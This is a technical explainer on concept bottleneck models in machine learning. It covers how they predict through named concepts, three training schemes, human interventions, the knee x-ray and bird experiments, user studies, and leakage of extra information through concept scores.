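# Concept bottleneck models: how they work, and what limits them beyond images and text

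## What a concept bottleneck model is and why it was proposed

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts, which are named properties a person could recognise in the input, then computes its output from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs.

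They motivate it with the example of a radiologist who uses a model to help grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis. If the model returns a high grade, she may want to know what the grade is based on, such as whether the model detected a bone spur, a bony outgrowth at the edge of the joint. She may also want to see whether the grade would come down if she told the model that the supposed spur is only an artefact of the image.

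An ordinary neural network gives her no way to find out. Engineers train it end to end, supplying x-rays and correct grades and letting the training procedure determine everything in between. The network has a long series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. These internal numbers are called latent features, and nobody has assigned them a meaning. Some combination of them may well track bone spurs, but no single number stands for "bone spur", so the radiologist has nothing to read or change.

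### From input to concepts to output

In the x-ray example, the input x is the image's pixels and the correct output y is the grade. Someone draws up a list of k concepts. The concept predictor, g, maps x to k concept scores, so that ĉ = g(x), and the task predictor, f, maps those scores to the output, so that ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)). (The hats mark predicted values.) The scores sit in the bottleneck layer, which has one unit per concept. The task predictor receives only these scores, so the x-ray can affect the predicted grade only through them.

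To turn almost any existing network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a term to the loss that trains each unit to match the label for its own concept. This requires concept labels, which record which concepts are present in each training example. After training, the model doesn't need these labels because it predicts the concepts itself. Task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) predicts y, and concept accuracy measures how well g(x) predicts the true concepts c.

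In a concept bottleneck model, a person can inspect only the concept scores and, if f is simple enough, the step from those scores to the output. The concept predictor is usually a large network with latent features of its own, and how it gets from pixels to a score of 0.9 for "bone spur" is as obscure as it would be without the bottleneck.

An invented example of that last step has three concepts and a linear f. The function multiplies each score by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias, which is 0.1 here.

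| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Hardened bone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions sum to 2.15, and adding the bias gives an output of 2.25. The bone spur accounts for most of it. Narrowing of the joint has a weight nearly as large, but it adds little for this patient because its score is low. If the radiologist rejects the spur and sets its score to 0, the output becomes 0 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.45. The drop of 1.80 equals the spur's contribution in the table. This always happens when f is linear, because the effect of changing one score does not depend on the others.

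The architecture does not require the task predictor to be simple or linear, though recent work such as *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for keeping the list of concepts short, still describes it as "simple (often linear)". A linear predictor cannot handle some tasks. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, give the example of an output that should be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. Adding the first concept must then raise the output if the second is absent and lower it if the second is present, and a single fixed weight cannot do both. A small neural network can, but it does not give a list of contributions to read.

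Debot and Marra therefore distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on quantities that mean something to a person, which is true whenever f takes only concepts as input. It has functional interpretability if a person can also follow the function itself, as with a linear layer, a few logic rules or a small decision tree. A bottleneck with a neural network on top has only representation interpretability. The radiologist can still change a score and see how the grade changes, but she cannot work out the change by hand.

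### Intervention

Changing a score in this way is called an intervention. A person replaces the predicted value ĉⱼ of one concept with another value and runs f again. The concept predictor is not rerun, and the other concept scores stay the same.

Most papers focus on correction, which makes sense when a person can judge the concepts more easily than the final answer, as when the colour of a bird's wing is easier to identify than its exact species. The same operation supports "what if" explanations of the kind the radiologist wanted, for example that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if its score for joint narrowing had been low. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds another use, which is giving the model a hint. A radiologist who already knows that a patient has bone spurs can enter that fact before the model processes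 the image, whereas it would be very hard to convey by editing pixels.

For yes-or-no concepts, the concept predictor usually computes a logit, an unbounded number that the sigmoid function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of about 2.2, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.9. If f takes the logits as input, a person intervening can't directly enter "certainly present", because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead enter the 95th percentile of that concept's logit over the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent", a choice they acknowledge is ad hoc.

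How can one tell whether interventions on a given model do any good? Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a quantity for this, intervenability. It is the average of

L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y),

where L is the prediction loss, a number that grows with the error, and c′ is the list of scores after a person has edited it. If true concept values reliably bring the output closer to the truth, the average is large. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as a test of whether the model uses its concepts at all, since a network could predict every concept correctly and still base its answer on something else.

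Koh and colleagues point out that setting the unit labelled "bone spur" to 0 has a clear meaning only if the unit tracks bone spurs. Concept accuracy on examples held out from training is only an estimate of how well it does so. If an irrelevant mark on the image accompanies nearly every spur in both the training and held-out data, a unit that responds to the mark will still score well.

### Three ways to train the two parts

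Koh and colleagues described three training schemes, and later work has mostly used the same ones. Let i index the training examples and j the concepts, and let Lᶜ and Lʸ be the losses for the concepts and the output.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor learns from inputs and concept labels, and the task predictor learns from the true labels without ever receiving a predicted score:

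choose g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ Lᶜ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

choose f to minimise Σᵢ Lʸ(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Sequential training fits g in the same way, holds it fixed as ĝ, and then trains f on the scores that ĝ produces:

choose f to minimise Σᵢ Lʸ(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training fits both at once to a weighted sum:

choose f and g to minimise Σᵢ [ Lʸ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Lᶜ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The weight λ sets how much concept errors contribute to the loss relative to output errors. With a large λ, the units' scores stay close to their labels. As λ grows to infinity, the scheme approaches sequential training, because the concept labels alone determine g. With a small λ, training can move the scores away from the labels where that improves the prediction. At λ = 0, the labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network with a layer of k units that have no more meaning than any other latent features.

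The choice between the schemes depends partly on how people will use the model. An independently trained f learns from true concept values, which are all zeros and ones, but in use it receives predicted scores such as 0.9 and 0.2, some of them plainly wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, the drawback of a scheme that otherwise keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning. Sequential training avoids the mismatch because f learns from g's scores. If g is bad at detecting hardened bone, f can learn to give that score little weight. Independent training has the advantage when a person replaces the scores with true values, because its f learned from such values and the sequentially trained f did not. Joint training fits f and g to each other most closely, and it is the only one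 of the three schemes in which errors in the final output change how g scores the concepts.

### The alternative: explaining a finished network

The developer must do a lot of work before training begins, choosing the concepts and collecting the labels. An alternative is to train an ordinary network and look for the concepts afterwards. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for doing this. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from the trained network's latent features. A related method, the concept activation vector, represents a concept as a direction in latent space, pointing from examples without the concept towards examples with it.

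A successful probe shows that information about bone spurs is present somewhere in the network, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues report the standard criticism that the probe, because it learns separately from the network, may pick up a mere correlation between the latent features and the concept. To find out whether the network uses the information, one would want to change the concept and see whether the output changes. Koh and colleagues consider this step the main weakness of probing, because even with a good probe it is unclear how to alter the latent features so that only this concept changes.

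The directions for concepts that tend to occur together can overlap. In photographs of celebrities, neckties and beards both occur mostly on men, so the directions for the two concepts come out similar. Pushing an image-generating network along the "necktie" direction may therefore add a moustache as well. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* and propose training the directions together while penalising the overlap. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept the network never used can look important merely because it tends to occur together with one the network did use. In language models, altering a latent feature can shift several concepts in the output even if the feature tracks only one concept when read, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement*.

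In a concept bottleneck model, the operation is trivial by comparison. The bone-spur score is one number in a known position, and overwriting it leaves the other k − 1 numbers unchanged. The new value can affect the grade because f computes the grade from these numbers. An ordinary network can also be trained to output concepts alongside the grade, but its grade does not depend on those outputs, so changing them has no effect on it.

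The contrast with probes is less sharp than it was in 2020, because Laguna and colleagues give a procedure for intervening on a finished network without rebuilding it. They train a probe on a small set of labelled examples. When a user supplies new concept values, they search for the latent features closest to the original ones from which the probe predicts the new values, then pass these features through the rest of the network. However, the probe's accuracy limits how well the edit works, and properties that the probe does not cover may change along with the one the user meant to change.

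### The model's concept and the world

An intervention changes a number inside a model. Koh and colleagues are explicit that it does not show what would happen if the property itself changed in the patient. In their example, arthritis causes swelling, but swelling does not cause arthritis. A model may still reasonably predict arthritis from swelling because the two occur together. If the model fails to detect the swelling, correcting that score can improve the prediction, but changing the swelling in the actual knee would not affect the arthritis.

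A linear f presents the concepts side by side as if they were causes of the output, so readers can easily mistake association for causation. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) consider a model that attributes a diagnosis of lung cancer to the concepts "smoker" and "cough". A reader might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk. The weights in the standard design reflect only associations in the training data, so a doctor who wants to know what to treat needs other evidence. De Felice and colleagues also object that this design treats concepts as independent of one another. Correcting "fire" to present does not change the score for "smoke", although a person would revise both. Their own model arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, so correcting one also updates those that depend on it.

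### Forerunners

The 2020 paper describes its approach as a return to the older idea of predicting named properties first. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) used this idea to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The system computed simple measurements from regions of the face, such as pixel values, the directions of brightness gradients and histograms of edges. Sixty-five separate classifiers used these measurements to score attributes like "bald", "eyeglasses" and "round jaw", and a final classifier compared the two photographs' scores. Labelling was the expensive part, as each attribute took at least 1,000 labelled examples. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels over a month, for less than $5,000.

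*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used a layer of attributes to recognise animals that did not appear in the training images. The 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes came from an existing table of how strongly people associate each animal with each attribute. A system that has learned to detect the attributes on some animals can identify a new animal from its row in the table.

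End-to-end networks soon predicted more accurately than either system, and Koh and colleagues note that this left an impression that one must choose between accuracy and concepts. The earlier systems were probably less accurate because they predicted concepts from features that were largely fixed in advance. Kumar's classifiers could select among measurements but could not invent new ones. For the animals, the dataset's page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, offers 30,475 images with six sets of pre-extracted features. An end-to-end network learns features that suit the task from the data. The 2020 design also does this, since its concept predictor is a deep network, and it adds the layer of named concepts on top.

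### What the list of concepts leaves out

Kumar and colleagues had already found that many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, a problem that better features do not solve. They therefore added a second set of classifiers that scored how closely a part of a face, such as the mouth, resembled the same part on one of 60 reference people. A strict bottleneck cannot use such additional scores because it predicts the output from the concepts alone. It can match an unrestricted network only if the concepts are complete, meaning that they capture everything in the input that is relevant to the output. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concepts are seldom complete in practice.

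Information that the list omits can reach the output through a side channel or through leakage. A side channel is a path that bypasses the named concepts, such as extra unlabelled units that f also takes as input. Developers add one on purpose to recover accuracy, but Debot and Marra warn that in the extreme case f could rely on it entirely and ignore the concepts. Leakage means that the concept scores themselves carry information about the output beyond what the named concepts mean. It needs no extra path, because training rewards a unit for predicting its concept and does not penalise it for encoding other information. For this reason, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) dispute the design's name in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that a layer with one unit per concept limits how many numbers pass through it, but not what information those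 numbers carry.

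## Knee x-rays and bird photographs: the 2020 experiments

Koh and colleagues tested whether a network loses accuracy when it must predict from only a short list of concepts, and whether correcting those concepts improves its predictions. Their two tasks were grading osteoarthritis in knee x-rays and identifying bird species in photographs. They trained concept bottleneck models independently, sequentially and jointly, and compared them with a standard model, a similar network trained without the concept labels.

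### The two datasets

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The 4,172 patients provide 36,369 data points, each for one knee at one of five visits. The output is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that runs from 0 to 4.

Radiologists also looked for 18 more specific features. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of these, including cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The other ten are bone spurs at four places in the joint, hardened bone at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Each has its own severity scale.

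Apart from joint-space narrowing, the radiologists recorded the features only for people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zeros for everyone else, so most of these people's concept labels follow from the grade and not from a separate look at the x-ray. Because the zeros don't distinguish grade 0 from grade 1, the researchers merged the two grades and used a scale from 0 to 3.

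The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes describe features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single online worker with no special knowledge of birds supplied each label, and the labels are noisy. One worker might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown.

To remove the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. Each species therefore has one fixed row of 112 zeros and ones, much like the animals in Lampert's table. Males and females of a species share a row even if they look different, and a bird whose belly is hidden in the photograph still gets its species' belly labels.

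### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

Both concept predictors were standard image networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. The task predictor was a single linear layer for birds and a small three-layer network for knees.

| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
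| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

The knee errors are root-mean-square errors, so a grade error of 0.418 means the model typically misses by about four tenths of a grade. The bird errors are shares of wrong answers.

On the knee x-rays, the joint and sequential bottleneck models had slightly lower errors than the standard model. On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the images, compared with 17.5% for the standard model. Joint training closed most of that gap, but it is also the scheme that can shift the concept scores to suit the output. Koh and colleagues summarised the results as showing no real trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, which fits the knee results better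 than the bird results.

The multitask row helps explain the knee result. It shows the results for an ordinary network that learned to predict the concepts alongside the output. This network did nearly as well as the joint model on knees and better than every other model on birds. The concept labels therefore seem to improve accuracy with or without a bottleneck, while the bottleneck adds the ability to intervene.

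The concept labels also reduced the amount of data the knee model needed. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays matched a standard model trained on all of them. The bird experiments showed no such saving, and the joint model did only slightly better than the standard one when data were scarce. Koh and colleagues suggest that collecting more labels on fewer x-rays could be worthwhile in medicine, because another patient's x-ray may be costly to obtain, while a doctor already looking at one can add a few labels at little extra cost.

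The last two columns of the table show results for the alternative of looking for concepts in a network that has already been trained. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on the standard model's latent features, but these recovered the concepts clearly less well than the bottleneck layer did. On knees, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck. On birds, the F1 score, which penalises both missed attributes and false detections, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck. Probes did no better on a self-explaining neural network, a design that encourages interpretable features without naming them in advance. A network trained without concept labels evidently doesn't learn the radiologists' concepts, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

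### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert in the intervention tests. For each correction, the program replaced the predicted score with the label from the dataset.

For the knee x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Two corrections reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model, whose task predictor had learned from true concept values, had slightly higher error than the other two models before any correction, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected.

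Two variations show that good accuracy beforehand doesn't guarantee this improvement. One was a joint model with λ = 0.01, a weight small enough to let the concept scores drift away from their labels. Entering the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse. (The joint bird model also used λ = 0.01, but the two tasks have different losses, so the same number doesn't have the same effect.)

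The other variation replaced the three-layer task predictor with a linear one. Task and concept accuracy before intervention were about the same, but corrections helped less. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. The grade may depend on combinations of features, which a weighted sum can only approximate, and the approximation may matter more once the concept values are exact. The result is a drawback for the design because the linear predictor is the version in which a person can follow how the concepts produce a grade.

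On birds, the simulated expert corrected related attributes together. A person who can see that a wing is black also knows that it isn't red, so one correction covered every wing-colour attribute. The expert corrected the groups in random order, and a large gain required several corrections. The independent model again benefited most. The joint model benefited more when its task predictor received probabilities instead of logits, but this raised its error without corrections from 0.199 to 0.224.

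In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested how much the order of corrections matters. They needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they corrected single bird attributes in random order, but only 12 when they started with the attributes whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5. Choosing this order adds almost no computation, since the model has already calculated the probabilities.

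The bird error fell to zero when every attribute was corrected, but the majority vote makes this almost inevitable. The "true" attributes of a photograph are the row for its species, so entering the complete row in effect tells the model the answer. A person looking at the photograph would enter what is visible, which can differ from the row. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, whose underparts are black in most of the photographs and white in a few. The model tends to identify the white-bellied birds correctly only if it wrongly scores their underparts as black, so correcting that score to white can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

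Hidden body parts cause a similar problem. Koh and colleagues set attributes to zero when the relevant part was not visible, so that the simulated expert would not report what nobody could see. But in the model, zero means "absent", not "unknown". Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, so intervention should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

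Shin and colleagues got much worse results on SkinCon, a collection of skin images that dermatologists have labelled with clinical concepts. Even with all the concepts corrected, the error stayed at around 29%. For models trained sequentially or jointly, corrections increased the error. Shin and colleagues suspect that the list of concepts leaves out things that matter for the diagnosis, and their tests on artificial data are consistent with this. After full correction, the error was about 13% when they hid half of the relevant concepts from the model and zero when they hid none.

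### Changed backgrounds

A standard model can learn to recognise a bird partly by its surroundings, which fails when the surroundings change. To test whether concept bottleneck models are less prone to this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one type of place for each species. In the training images, for example, all black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths. They reshuffled the places for the test images, so the cuckoos might then appear in coffee shops.

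The standard model got 62.7% of the test images wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. On ordinary photographs, the standard model was the most accurate of the four. The other three probably did better here because many species share each attribute. In the training images, the background identified the species exactly, but black wings appeared in front of many types of background, so the background was a poor guide to whether the wings were black.

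The protection was only partial, since an error of 48.2% is still more than twice the joint model's error on ordinary photographs, and the concept error also doubled, to about 7%. The test also favoured concept bottlenecks, because it tied the backgrounds to the species and not to the attributes. If most black-winged birds had appeared over water, the concept predictor could have learned to detect water instead of black wings. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

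### When concepts should help

To understand why the knee models did so well, Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of the input's d dimensions plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the output is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a standard model that predicts the output directly from the input.

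The comparison concerns excess error, which is how far a model's mean squared error lies above that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows without limit,

(excess error of the bottleneck) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The standard model estimates d weights from outputs that contain both kinds of noise, so for large n its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. In the bottleneck, the task predictor estimates only k weights from the noisy outputs, which adds at most about kσ_Y²/n to the excess error. The concept predictor uses all d inputs but is trained on concept labels, which are free of the output noise, so it adds about dσ_C²/n. Adding these two terms and dividing by the standard model's excess error gives the bound.

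Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10 concepts, with σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1. The bound is then (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If instead σ_Y² = 0.1 and σ_C² = 1, the bound is 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears. Concepts help most when they are few compared with the inputs and when people can label them more reliably than the output.

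The analysis also assumes that the input affects the output only through the listed concepts. That is why the bound never exceeds 1 when there are no more concepts than inputs. If the list left out something relevant, the bottleneck would have an error that the formula leaves out and that no amount of data could remove. The comparison also favors the bottleneck because its two parts learn from separate sets of n examples, while the standard model gets only one set.

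### Why these tasks suited the design

The knee task nearly meets the completeness assumption, because doctors define the grade by the concepts. The clinical paper *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity and their correlation with Kellgren–Lawrence grade* lists the criteria. Grade 2 means definite bone spurs and possibly a narrowed joint space. Grade 3 means definite spurs, moderate narrowing and some hardened bone. Grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing and severe hardening. The task predictor therefore had to learn a rule that radiologists had already written down. The main item missing from the ten concepts is bone deformity, which is also in the criteria for grades 3 and 4.

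Birdwatchers identify species by their visible markings, although the 112 attributes don't define a species, and the majority vote made the attributes consistent within each species. For both the x-rays and the birds, experts had settled on the vocabulary long before anyone built the model, and the labels already existed. Koh and colleagues recommend the design for such settings, especially in medicine, where standard concepts often define the diagnosis. Where no such vocabulary exists, they suggest asking people to propose concepts that distinguish pairs of examples.

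### Replacing the simulated expert with people

The simulated expert made no mistakes, as judged by the dataset's labels. Koh and colleagues thought that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, since most of the concept labels in the knee data came from a single radiologist rather than a panel, but they said that only studies with people could establish this.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected more realistic corrections. They asked 89 online workers to describe two bird photographs each and say how likely each option was, such as each possible wing colour. The workers tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones. When Collins and colleagues entered these answers into a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by several numbers, some answers corrected a wrong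 prediction and others made a right one wrong. This was a hard test, because the models had previously got about half of the photographs wrong.

In that study, people supplied labels but did not use the model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnose skin images with a model's help. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game Blackjack with a model's help. The doctors' 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis 14 times. Doctors who intervened were right in 78.6% of cases, and those who did not were right in 78.0%. Among the card players, seeing the concepts improved accuracy, but being able to change them did not significantly improve it further. In most groups, participants' edits made the concept scores more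 accurate but did not improve the model's final answers.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) object that these groups were too small, with 13 card players in each, and that participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider. Their own two studies are much larger, with 705 participants after exclusions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 decided which of two similar sparrow species a photograph showed.

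Each participant judged ten items and received one of four levels of support: none, the model's answer alone, the answer with the detected concepts, or the answer with concepts the participant could switch on and off. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

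| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the differences among the three were not significant. Showing the concepts helped when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. For sparrows, people did significantly better with either version that showed concepts than with no support. Seeing only the answer did not help significantly, but the difference between seeing the concepts and seeing only the answer was not significant either.

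The participants used the editing feature roughly as its designers intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. The simulated expert in the 2020 experiments would have corrected every wrong concept it was asked about. In each study, about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never changed any.

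For sparrows, participants were right on 88% of the items where they edited a concept and 79% of the items where they didn't. For emails, there was no difference. When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never edited, accuracy in the editable sparrow group rose to 86%, just significantly better than in the answer-only group (p = 0.049).

Their claim that the interactive model beats an ordinary one rests on this fragile comparison. People who choose to edit may be more careful, and excluding those who don't edit undoes the random assignment for one group only. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That is a fair point, though careful people might also gain more from a task in which the evidence is plainly visible.

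They conclude that these models help when people find the task hard, when the concepts are easy to recognise, and when people interact with them. The sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and had clearer concepts, so the studies cannot show which difference mattered.

The sparrow model's mistakes came almost entirely from its concept predictor. Given the labelled concepts, its task predictor identified all 59 test photographs correctly, but the full model identified only 81.4%. It detected the feature presented to participants as "crested head" in just 30% of the photographs labelled as having it. In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues examined photographs where the model's final answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. Participants who could not edit the concepts seemed more likely to reject the right answer as the number of wrong concepts grew, while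 those who could edit them did not. The effect was small, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

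## Concept scores that carry more than the named concept

One of the joint knee models in the 2020 experiments got slightly worse when it received the true concept values. The likely reason is that its predicted scores carried extra information about the grade (leakage), and correcting them erased it.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the mechanism with an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so neither concept distinguishes them. But suppose the concept predictor gives "fur" a score of 0.60 for every cat and 0.61 for every dog. To a person, both scores mean that fur is probably present. A linear task predictor can multiply the score by 1,000 and subtract 605, which gives −5 for cats and +5 for dogs. The sigmoid function turns these into a probability of being a dog that is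 below 1% for cats and above 99% for dogs.

Correcting the score now does harm. If a person sees a furry cat and sets "fur" to 1, the result becomes 1,000 − 605 = 395, and the model classifies the cat as a dog with full confidence.

Joint training encourages this kind of code because it minimizes the sum of the two losses. Suppose that half the animals are cats, and that each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If every animal scored 0.61 for fur, the model could only guess, and its output loss would be 0.69. Lowering the cats' score to 0.60 raises the average concept loss by about 0.008 and cuts the output loss to about 0.007. The total loss falls even at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.01, the weight in the 2020 bird model, the concept loss has little effect on the total.

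An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse, because the more useful information the list leaves out, the more the model can improve its predictions by encoding that information in the concept scores. If the list included "retractable claws", the task predictor could separate most cats from dogs by using that concept as intended, and a code hidden in the fur score would add little.

### Early evidence

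Leakage can occur even with sequential training, in which the concept predictor is trained without the output labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and the true concept labels were useless for the task. A model that used only those labels would be right 50% of the time, but the sequentially trained model was right 69% of the time.

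Concept scores carry extra information because each score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". A digit that looks a little more like a 4 gets a slightly higher score, so the scores preserve some of the differences among the images. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

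Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, which they defined by cutting the space of pixel values with random planes. As they added more of these concepts, accuracy approached the 99% that a similar network reached directly from the pixels. The same effect may help explain why some later image classifiers work well with lists of meaningless concepts.

Another of their experiments tested what happens when a relevant concept is missing. Each example had three independent hidden numbers, and the output was 1 if at least two of them were positive. The three natural concepts were whether each number was positive, but the model received labels for only two. When those two agree, they determine the output. When they disagree, both outputs are equally likely, so a model that knows only these two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time. Jointly trained models with λ of 0.1 or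 less were right more than 90% of the time, because both units had picked up information about the third concept. Adding an extra unlabeled unit did not solve the problem. It did not reliably learn the missing concept, and in some runs it carried information about the other two.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran a similar test on the knee x-rays. They trained models with one of the ten concepts at a time and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across concepts. The joint models had lower errors, from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Evidently the single concept unit encoded much of the grade itself. The sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

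Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which parts of a bird photograph the concept scores depended on, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened under independent training too, so the output loss cannot be the only cause. Part of the cause may be that the majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same labels, so anything that identifies the species also helps to predict the colour of its legs.

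Saliency maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods were a poor fit for concept bottlenecks. Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study by Raman and colleagues in which models still predicted some concepts when the part of the image showing them was completely covered.

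### Measuring leakage

Mahinpei and Margeloiu detected leakage by building cases in which the concepts could not account for the model's accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) instead defines two scores that measure leakage in a trained model. Both use mutual information, I(a; b), the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b.

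Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the output, compared with the concept's true value. In essence, it is the average over all concepts of

I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y).

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other, averaged over all pairs:

I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" is the same for every animal, so it carries no information about the species. The fur score identifies the species exactly, which provides one bit of information when cats and dogs are equally common, so the concepts-task leakage for "fur" is one bit. Interconcept leakage would occur if, for instance, the fur score also encoded whether the animal had a tail.

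Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves under intervention, and do so better than earlier measures. But a low score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of benchmarks for these models, computed both scores for four designs, training each once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. An energy-based design scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the output from the image rather than from its concepts.

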